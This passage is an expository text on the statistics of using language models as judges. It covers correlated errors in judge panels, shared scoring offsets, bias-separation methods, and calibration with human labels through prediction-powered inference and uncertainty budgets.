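*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether correlated errors can explain how well juries perform. Judges from two model families, Qwen3 and MiniMax, chose the better of two answers in 419 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark and 894 pairs from the broader PandaLM benchmark. In the main experiment, each jury was a single model sampled several times with some deliberate randomness, and the majority decided.

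Their model gives each pair of answers its own probability that a vote will be correct. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose mean is the judge's accuracy and whose spread depends on ρ, the measured correlation between the errors of different votes. At ρ = 0, every pair has the same probability and the votes are independent. At ρ = 1, the judge is always right on some pairs and always wrong on the others, so extra votes change nothing. If a judge is 80% accurate, a jury of five votes would be right 94% of the time with independent votes, but only 81% of the time at ρ = 0.7.

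The real juries behaved much more like the second case. Predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Including the measured correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points, and all the corrected predictions were off by less than 2 points. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 juries and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax juries.

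Extra votes therefore made little difference. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The gain from one vote to five is about eight of the 419 pairs, which could easily be chance. If the five votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 43%, because the model was wrong more often than right.

Repeated votes from one model are an extreme case because they share all of that model's biases. Yang and colleagues also combined models from different families, but these juries were still less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent.

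In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the shortfall for a panel of nine models from seven families. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two answers. For the first three datasets, the reference answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

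| Dataset | Panel accuracy | Predicted if errors were independent | Best single judge | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

The last column uses the formula given earlier for the equivalent number of benchmarks. On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

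The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a publisher needs labelled answers to find out which judge is best. The nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average. Ambiguity in the items doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Many items were ambiguous, and a judge that disagreed with a narrow human majority was not necessarily wrong, but on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

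Mixing model families helped little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking all the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried more complex voting rules, including one that gave accurate judges more weight, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

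Correlated errors make unanimity much less reassuring. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared language models' predictions with the actual results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to different users. Two judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as either agreed with the actual results. Panels of 16 votes were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes. Requiring unanimous votes from two judges improved the predictions somewhat, but only 21% of the tests met that requirement.

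A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no explanation. On seven sets of texts with graded ratings, the four judges agreed more closely with one another than with the human labels. For Jev's 84 most confident errors on these sets, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. The judges' median verdict was never significantly better than the verdict of the most accurate judge.

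The judges may have been harsh on the English learners' essays because they lacked the raters' marking conventions, and that lack could also explain some of this agreement. In that case, the judges would all be wrong in the same way by the raters' standard, without the models themselves sharing a flaw. Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier-like model, largely avoided the others' severity on those essays. One version matched the human label on them 51% of the time, compared with 30% for the best language model.

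### An offset common to the whole panel

Judges can share a large offset. All 11 judges scored below the human raters on all four of Sunkavalli's English essay sets, by an average of 19.4% of the score range.

A panel of all 11 judges would have an average offset of −19.4%, which is further from the human raters than seven of the judges are individually. Taking the median instead would not help much, because the middle judge had an offset of −18.4%.

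This follows from the panel formula. The judge-specific part of the offset had a standard deviation of 4.4% of the range. Averaging five judges would reduce this to 4.4/√5, or 2.0%, but would leave the common part at 19.4%. The typical size of the total offset would therefore fall only from √(19.4² + 4.4²) = 19.9% to 19.5%. Measured from the human standard, the judges' errors behave as if r were 19.4²/19.9², or about 0.95.

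An offset of this size can change which essays pass. On the first essay set, Sunkavalli set the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and used the second human rater's scores as the reference. Essays that the first human rater failed but should have passed made up 4% of the whole set. For the judges, this share ranged from 11% to 86%, with a median of 66%.

If the condensed scoring guides caused some of this severity, adding judges with the same guides would not correct it. Varying the wording, as in the study of sentiment and toxicity, might help if the versions erred in different directions, but not if they all left out the same conventions.

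### Telling quality from a shared bias

A publisher might hope to find the bias by studying the pattern of agreement among the judges. The difficulty is that judges can agree because an answer is good or because it has some other feature they all like, such as length. Let q be the quality of an answer and b its length, both measured so that they have mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that they are independent and Gaussian. Suppose that two judges give these scores:

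A = 2q + b and B = q + 2b

Each score has variance 5, and their correlation is 0.8. Judge A responds mainly to quality (q) and judge B mainly to length (b). Swapping the roles of q and b gives A = q + 2b and B = 2q + b. The variances and the correlation stay the same, but B is now the better judge. A publisher therefore can't determine which case is real from the scores alone, however many it collects.

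*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a panel of any size. Even with unlimited data and no random noise, it is impossible to tell from the judges' scores alone which pattern of agreement reflects quality. A method that uses only those scores must therefore add an assumption.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. For numerical ratings, the method splits the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix into one part that describes direct links between particular judges and another that describes a few hidden factors affecting many judges at once. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the rest as shared biases, then weights the judges accordingly. If the assumption is doubtful, the tester can instead identify the quality factor with a small set of human-rated answers.

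They tested the method on 12 public datasets with 11 to 20 small open-weight judges. On the six datasets with numerical ratings, it reduced the average error by 17.4% compared with simply averaging the judges. The largest reported improvement, 26.8%, is relative to a majority vote on the UltraFeedback dataset. A simple average did much better than the vote there, and the method improved on that average by only about 9%.

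On the other six datasets, the judges had to classify answers or choose between two. One of the method's two versions was the most accurate on five of these datasets, but the choice of version made a large difference. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote. A publisher without labels could not be sure which version to trust.

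Shin and Sala replace part of the assumption with an experiment. They change a feature such as formatting, length or the order of two answers, while trying to keep the quality the same, and have the same judges score both versions. In the example above, making an answer one unit longer raises A by 1 point and B by 2 if A is the better judge, and raises A by 2 and B by 1 if B is better. The publisher can therefore tell which judge is better. If it is A, the combination 2A − B equals 3q, which does not depend on length.

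With a real panel, the method records how much each judge's score changed for each pair of versions, and collects these changes in a matrix G. It reduces the parts of the scores that respond most to the rewrites, then chooses weights w for the judges that make

variance of the weighted score across answers / (wᵀGw + a penalty for large weights)

as large as possible. The numerator favors weights that preserve differences between answers, and the denominator counts against weights that respond strongly to the rewrites. This requires judges that differ in their sensitivity. If quality and length affected every judge in the same proportions, no choice of weights could separate them.

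Compared with the best existing method for each of 12 datasets, the method reduced the average error on numerical ratings by 7.4% and raised accuracy on the other tasks by 2.2 percentage points. The largest gains were 26.8% on Yelp reviews and 5.3 points on RewardBench 2. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it did slightly worse than *CARE*. In a separate test, adding rich formatting to answers changed the simple average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale, and the method reduced this change to 0.30.

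The improvements are useful but leave much of the error in place. They come from panels of models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may not carry over to the stronger judges that many publishers use. The experiment can also only reveal biases that someone thinks to test for. If a rewrite accidentally makes an answer clearer or less accurate, the method will count some of the judges' response to quality as bias.

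Neither method can detect a judge offset that adds the same amount to every score. The offset cancels in the difference between the original and rewritten answers' scores, and it leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. If both judges in the example score every answer 3 points too high, 2A − B no longer depends on length, but it is still 3 points too high.

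## Correcting a shared offset with trusted labels

Adding or reweighting judges leaves a common offset in place because it adds no outside information about the right grades. Trusted labels, usually grades from careful human experts, provide that information. They are expensive, so a tester normally has them for only a small part of a suite and has to decide how far the error found there applies to the rest.

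### One benchmark with known answers

D'Agostini calls this problem indirect calibration. A laboratory measures two quantities with the same instrument and then learns the exact value of the first, perhaps because it was a reference standard. The laboratory can then infer something about the instrument's zero, and therefore about the second quantity.

In a benchmark suite, experts might grade every answer on benchmark 1. The tester then knows its true value t₁ and can calculate

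D = y₁ − t₁ = c + e₁

D is an imperfect measure of the offset c, because it also contains the benchmark's independent error e₁, with standard uncertainty σ₁. The tester now has two estimates of c. One is D, with variance σ₁², and the other is the earlier best guess of zero, with variance σ_c². Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

ĉ = D × σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ₁²)

and the variance that remains in the offset is

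1 / (1/σ_c² + 1/σ₁²)

With σ_c = 3 and σ₁ = 1, the fraction in the first formula is 0.9. If the judge scored benchmark 1 four points too high, the tester subtracts 3.6 points from each of the other scores, and the offset's remaining uncertainty is √0.9, or 0.95 points. Subtracting the full four points would be right only if σ₁ were zero. If σ₁ were as large as σ_c, the best correction would be half the difference. (A tester with good reason to expect a harsh judge should replace the guess of zero with the expected offset.)

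For the average of ten other benchmarks, the correction reduces the variance from 9.4 to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, and the uncertainty from 3.07 to 1.14 points. If the corrected average is 92 and the threshold is 90, the chance of a wrong pass is about 4%, compared with 26% without the correction.

The remaining 0.95 points of uncertainty are shared, like the original offset, because the tester subtracts the same number from every score. If the judge was really three points too generous, all ten corrected scores are 0.6 points too low. With a hundred benchmarks the uncertainty is still 0.97 points, so any further improvement has to come from the labels.

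The number of labels needed depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 10% of right-or-wrong verdicts, the difference on a single answer has a standard deviation of about 32 points, and σ₁ is about 32/√n for n labelled answers:

| Labelled answers | Anchor uncertainty | Remaining offset uncertainty | Uncertainty of the ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.00 | 3.07 |
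| 100 | 3.16 | 2.18 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 1.83 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

### When the offset changes between benchmarks

This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same error everywhere, but the error varied across Sunkavalli's four sets of English essays. Subtracting each judge's set 1 offset from its set 7 scores would have reduced the average size of the offset across the 11 judges from 30.7% of the score range to 8.5%. The same correction on set 8 would have raised it from 8.3% to 15.8% and left eight of the 11 judges further from the human raters than with no correction.

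The transfer between languages was unreliable too. Shifts in the judges' severity from the Portuguese essays to the English ones ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Sunkavalli cautions against carrying a calibration from one context to another.

The model can include this by giving the judge an extra offset on each benchmark, independent of the others, with variance σ_g². D then measures c with a variance of σ₁² + σ_g². Take a total offset variance of 9, as before, but let half of it be specific to each benchmark, so that σ_c² and σ_g² are both 4.5. Without any labels, the average of ten benchmarks has an uncertainty of 2.31 points. An anchor with σ₁ = 1 on one other benchmark leaves

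(4 + 4.5)/10 + 1/(1/4.5 + 1/5.5) = 0.85 + 2.48 = 3.33

or 1.82 points. Even perfect labels on that one benchmark would leave 1.76.

Spreading the 1,000 labels across the ten benchmarks, 100 on each, works much better. The mean difference between judge and experts then measures the suite's average offset directly, without transferring an estimate from one benchmark to the others. This reduces the uncertainty to about 1.11 points.

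### A test with anchor essays

Sunkavalli also tried out the simplest correction on the Portuguese essays. In each of 200 random splits, 400 essays served as the test set and the anchors came from the rest. The correction subtracted each judge's mean difference from the human scores on the anchors. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on a single test essay, averaged over the judges, on the scale of 1,000:

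| Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

A more flexible method, which matches each judge score to the human score of the same rank, did worse than the simple subtraction because it overfitted the anchors. Its error was 178 points.

These figures understate how much the correction helps a benchmark average. Most of the remaining 160 points is disagreement about particular essays, some of it due to errors in the human scores, and much of that disagreement averages out over hundreds of essays. The uncertainty of the estimated offset does not average out. It is roughly 160/√n, or 51, 29 and 16 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors. Going from 30 anchors to 100 improves the grading of a single essay by only two points, but it almost halves the uncertainty that the offset adds to an average.

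Decisions about individual essays remained poor. With a pass mark of 600, the judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After a correction based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The total error rate fell from 57% to 26%, which Sunkavalli still considers too high for unassisted pass-or-fail decisions.

The rise in wrongful passes would worry a safety team. An overly harsh judge accidentally provides a safety margin, and the correction removes it. The team can then raise the acceptance limit to restore a margin of known size.

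### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

For yes-or-no verdicts there is no single offset to subtract, but the tester can solve the earlier formula for the reported rate, q = f + (s − f)p, for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 36 of 40 answers that experts consider harmful and 4 of 200 that they consider safe, so s = 0.90 and f = 0.02. On a new set of 1,000 answers, it flags 64. The corrected harm rate is (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88, or 5.0%. Its standard uncertainty is about 1.4 points, and the largest part comes from estimating f with only 200 safe answers.

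Lee and colleagues point out that this correction still works when the labelled set has a different mix of good and bad answers from the test set, as long as s and f are the same in both. Subtracting an average offset can fail when the mixes differ. For example, on a labelled set in which half the answers are harmful, this judge's rate is four points too low. Adding four points to the 6.4% would give 10.4%, more than twice the true rate.

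Lee and colleagues extend the method to more than two grades by replacing s and f with a table of how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. If the error rates depend on something measurable, such as answer length, the tester can correct short and long answers separately and average the results.

Dividing by J = s − f magnifies errors when J is small. If J = 0.2, a one-point error in q becomes a five-point error in p. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by J, partly because J does not depend on how common the counted property is. The correction can also produce impossible values. If the judge in the example flagged only 15 of the 1,000 answers, the estimated harm rate would be −0.6%. In practice the tester would report zero, with an upper limit.

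### Prediction-powered inference

Another method needs no error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades on a labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge accepts 72% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade a random 200 of them and accept 138, or 69%, while the judge accepts 148 of the same 200, or 74%. The experts' rate is 5 points lower than the judge's, so subtracting 5 points from 72% gives a corrected estimate of 67%. This is below the experts' 69% because the judge accepted a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly better than the rest.

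If the judge and the experts disagree on 20 of the 200 answers, the estimate has a standard uncertainty of about 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 points using the experts' labels alone. The uncertainty is smaller because the differences between judge and experts vary less than the experts' grades.

With a poor judge the differences can vary more than the grades, and the method then does worse than the labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by adjusting how much the judge counts:

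estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance. Here that λ is about 0.8, which gives an estimate of 67.4%.

Neither version assumes that the judge's error is constant, but the labelled answers must represent the full set. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) advises drawing them at random, with at least 30 for each condition being compared. The labelled answers should not be used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look better on them than on the rest.

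A publisher can apply the method to each benchmark in a suite using a separate set of labels. The errors in the corrections are then independent, so averaging over benchmarks shrinks them. With 100 labels on each of ten benchmarks and disagreement on 10% of answers, each correction is uncertain by about 3.2 points, but the average correction is uncertain by only about 1.0 point. Adding an eleventh benchmark would reduce this further if it had 100 labels of its own, but not if its correction were taken from the other ten.

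The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on uncorrected judge ratings were most likely to give false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on the usual scales, a range often described as almost perfect. This is probably because a small bias is more likely to look statistically significant when the ratings have little random noise.

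### Calibration borrowed from another model

Estimating s and f once and reusing them would save the cost of labelling a fresh sample for every new AI model. Fiedler tested this on the MMLU-Pro answers of Gemma and Qwen described earlier, correcting both models' scores with error rates estimated from Qwen's answers only.

A shared calibration divides the reported difference between the models by J. In biology, where the judge Mistral Large had put the models in the wrong order, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction enlarged the mistake instead of removing it:

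| Method, biology questions | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, shared calibration gave an estimate of −21.8 points, also with an interval well below zero. Separate calibration avoided this false confidence but was too noisy to be useful, because J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

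This problem is not specific to one formula. Fiedler shows that any unbiased method that relies on shared error rates has to divide by J, and that PPI++ turns into the same correction if it borrows another model's labels. If the judge's true rates for model A are s_A and f_A and the tester uses s_B and f_B from model B, A's corrected score is off by

[p(s_A − s_B) + (1 − p)(f_A − f_B)] / (s_B − f_B)

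where p is A's true rate. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and the difference between them. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is not a guarantee. In mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, with both intervals excluding zero.

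Li found the same problem with successive versions of a coding agent. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Noise explains only part of this increase. The correction multiplied the average error by 5.2 with the real judges, but by about 1.7 with simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the version in this way. The real judges' median J was between 0.19 and 0.38, so even small changes in their error rates had large effects.

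### How many labels a judge can save

A judge's value to a tester who already has some labels depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. According to Li, a 2025 paper by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proves that the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Doubling the value of the labels therefore requires ρ² = 0.5, or a correlation of 0.71. The paper's subtitle, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data", refers to frontier evaluation, where the judge may be no better at the task than the model it grades.

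Arawjo gives a version for a limited number N of answers, of which n have labels:

effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

In the example of 200 labels among 10,000 answers, ρ² is about 0.58, so combining the labels with the judge's scores gives about the same precision as 460 labels alone. Arawjo's simulations suggest that using a judge is worthwhile when ρ² is at least about 0.4, the level at which the average gain was a factor of 1.57. Below 0.2, a tester may as well use only the human labels.

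The formula (q − f)/(s − f) can do worse than this, because it uses the labels only to learn about the judge and ignores what they reveal directly about the model. Even with unlimited judged answers and a random labelled sample, it beats the human labels alone only if

[p s(1 − s) + (1 − p) f(1 − f)] / J² < p(1 − p)

If half of the answers are correct, the corrected score is more precise than human labels alone only when the judge is right on more than about 85% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. If only 5% are correct, or only 5% are incorrect, the judge needs about 96%. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of current judges on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough, although the stronger judges were closer.

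Judges save even fewer labels when the models being compared are similar. Li shows that, under simple assumptions, the gain above 1 is multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − r_ε) when estimating the difference between two versions. Here r is the correlation between the versions' true results across tasks, and r_ε is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Two versions of an agent mostly solve the same issues (r was 0.62), so the judge has few informative differences to use.

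With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% interval for the difference averaged 14.9 points wide using test results alone, 14.2 using PPI++, and 19.8 using the original version of prediction-powered inference. PPI++ narrowed the interval only modestly, but it is far safer than relying on the judge alone, whose 95% intervals contained the true difference only 80% of the time.

Shen and colleagues try to get more from the same labels by estimating p, s and f together. They choose the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable, but restrict s and f to ranges that the labelled answers support, by default their 75% credible intervals. Their formulas imply that knowing s and f exactly would make the 200 labels in the example as informative as almost 5,900, instead of 460.

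The actual gains are much smaller, because the ranges come from the same few labels. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the restriction reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which makes the typical error about 5% smaller. When labels were scarce, grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group raised the reduction to about 30%.

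Imposing the wrong values for s and f creates a bias that does not shrink as the data grow. With few labels, the method can still be better if it reduces the variance by more than the bias adds to the error, but with enough labels PPI++ is more accurate. A publisher with several hundred labels per benchmark has little reason to risk the bias.

### An uncertainty budget for a suite average

Metrologists list sources of uncertainty in a table called an uncertainty budget. The budget below is for an invented suite of ten equally weighted benchmarks, all graded by the same judge, on which a model averages 95.3. Experts labelled 1,000 answers on a separate anchor benchmark, and the judge's score there was four points too high.

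The anchor difference D has a standard error of 1 point. The tester also believes that the judge's offset varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 1 point, so D measures the shared offset with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Before the labelling, the shared offset had a standard deviation of σ_c = 3, so the correction is 4 × 9/11, or 3.3 points, and the corrected average is 92.0. The shared offset's remaining variance is 1/(1/9 + 1/2) = 1.64.

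The experts may also depart from the reference procedure that defines the true score. The tester judges that the resulting error is at most 1 point in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.58 points.

| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | One benchmark | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Type A | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
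| Variation between runs | Type A | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Judge's offset specific to a benchmark | Type B | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| **Judge's shared offset after correction** | Types A and B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| **Experts' shared departure from the reference** | Type B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Total | | 2.63 | 1.57 | 1.42 |

The totals are the square roots of the summed squares. The publisher could report the result as 92.0 ± 0.7 (independent) ± 1.4 (shared). The two shared lines account for about 80% of the variance with ten benchmarks and almost all of it with a hundred.

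With a threshold of 90, the acceptance limit would have to be 92.6 to keep the chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%, and this model would narrowly miss it. If the experts had instead labelled 100 answers on each of the ten benchmarks, the total uncertainty would have been about 1.28 points and the limit 92.1. Labelling more answers could lower the limit further, but only until the experts' own uncertainty of 0.58 points became the largest shared term.
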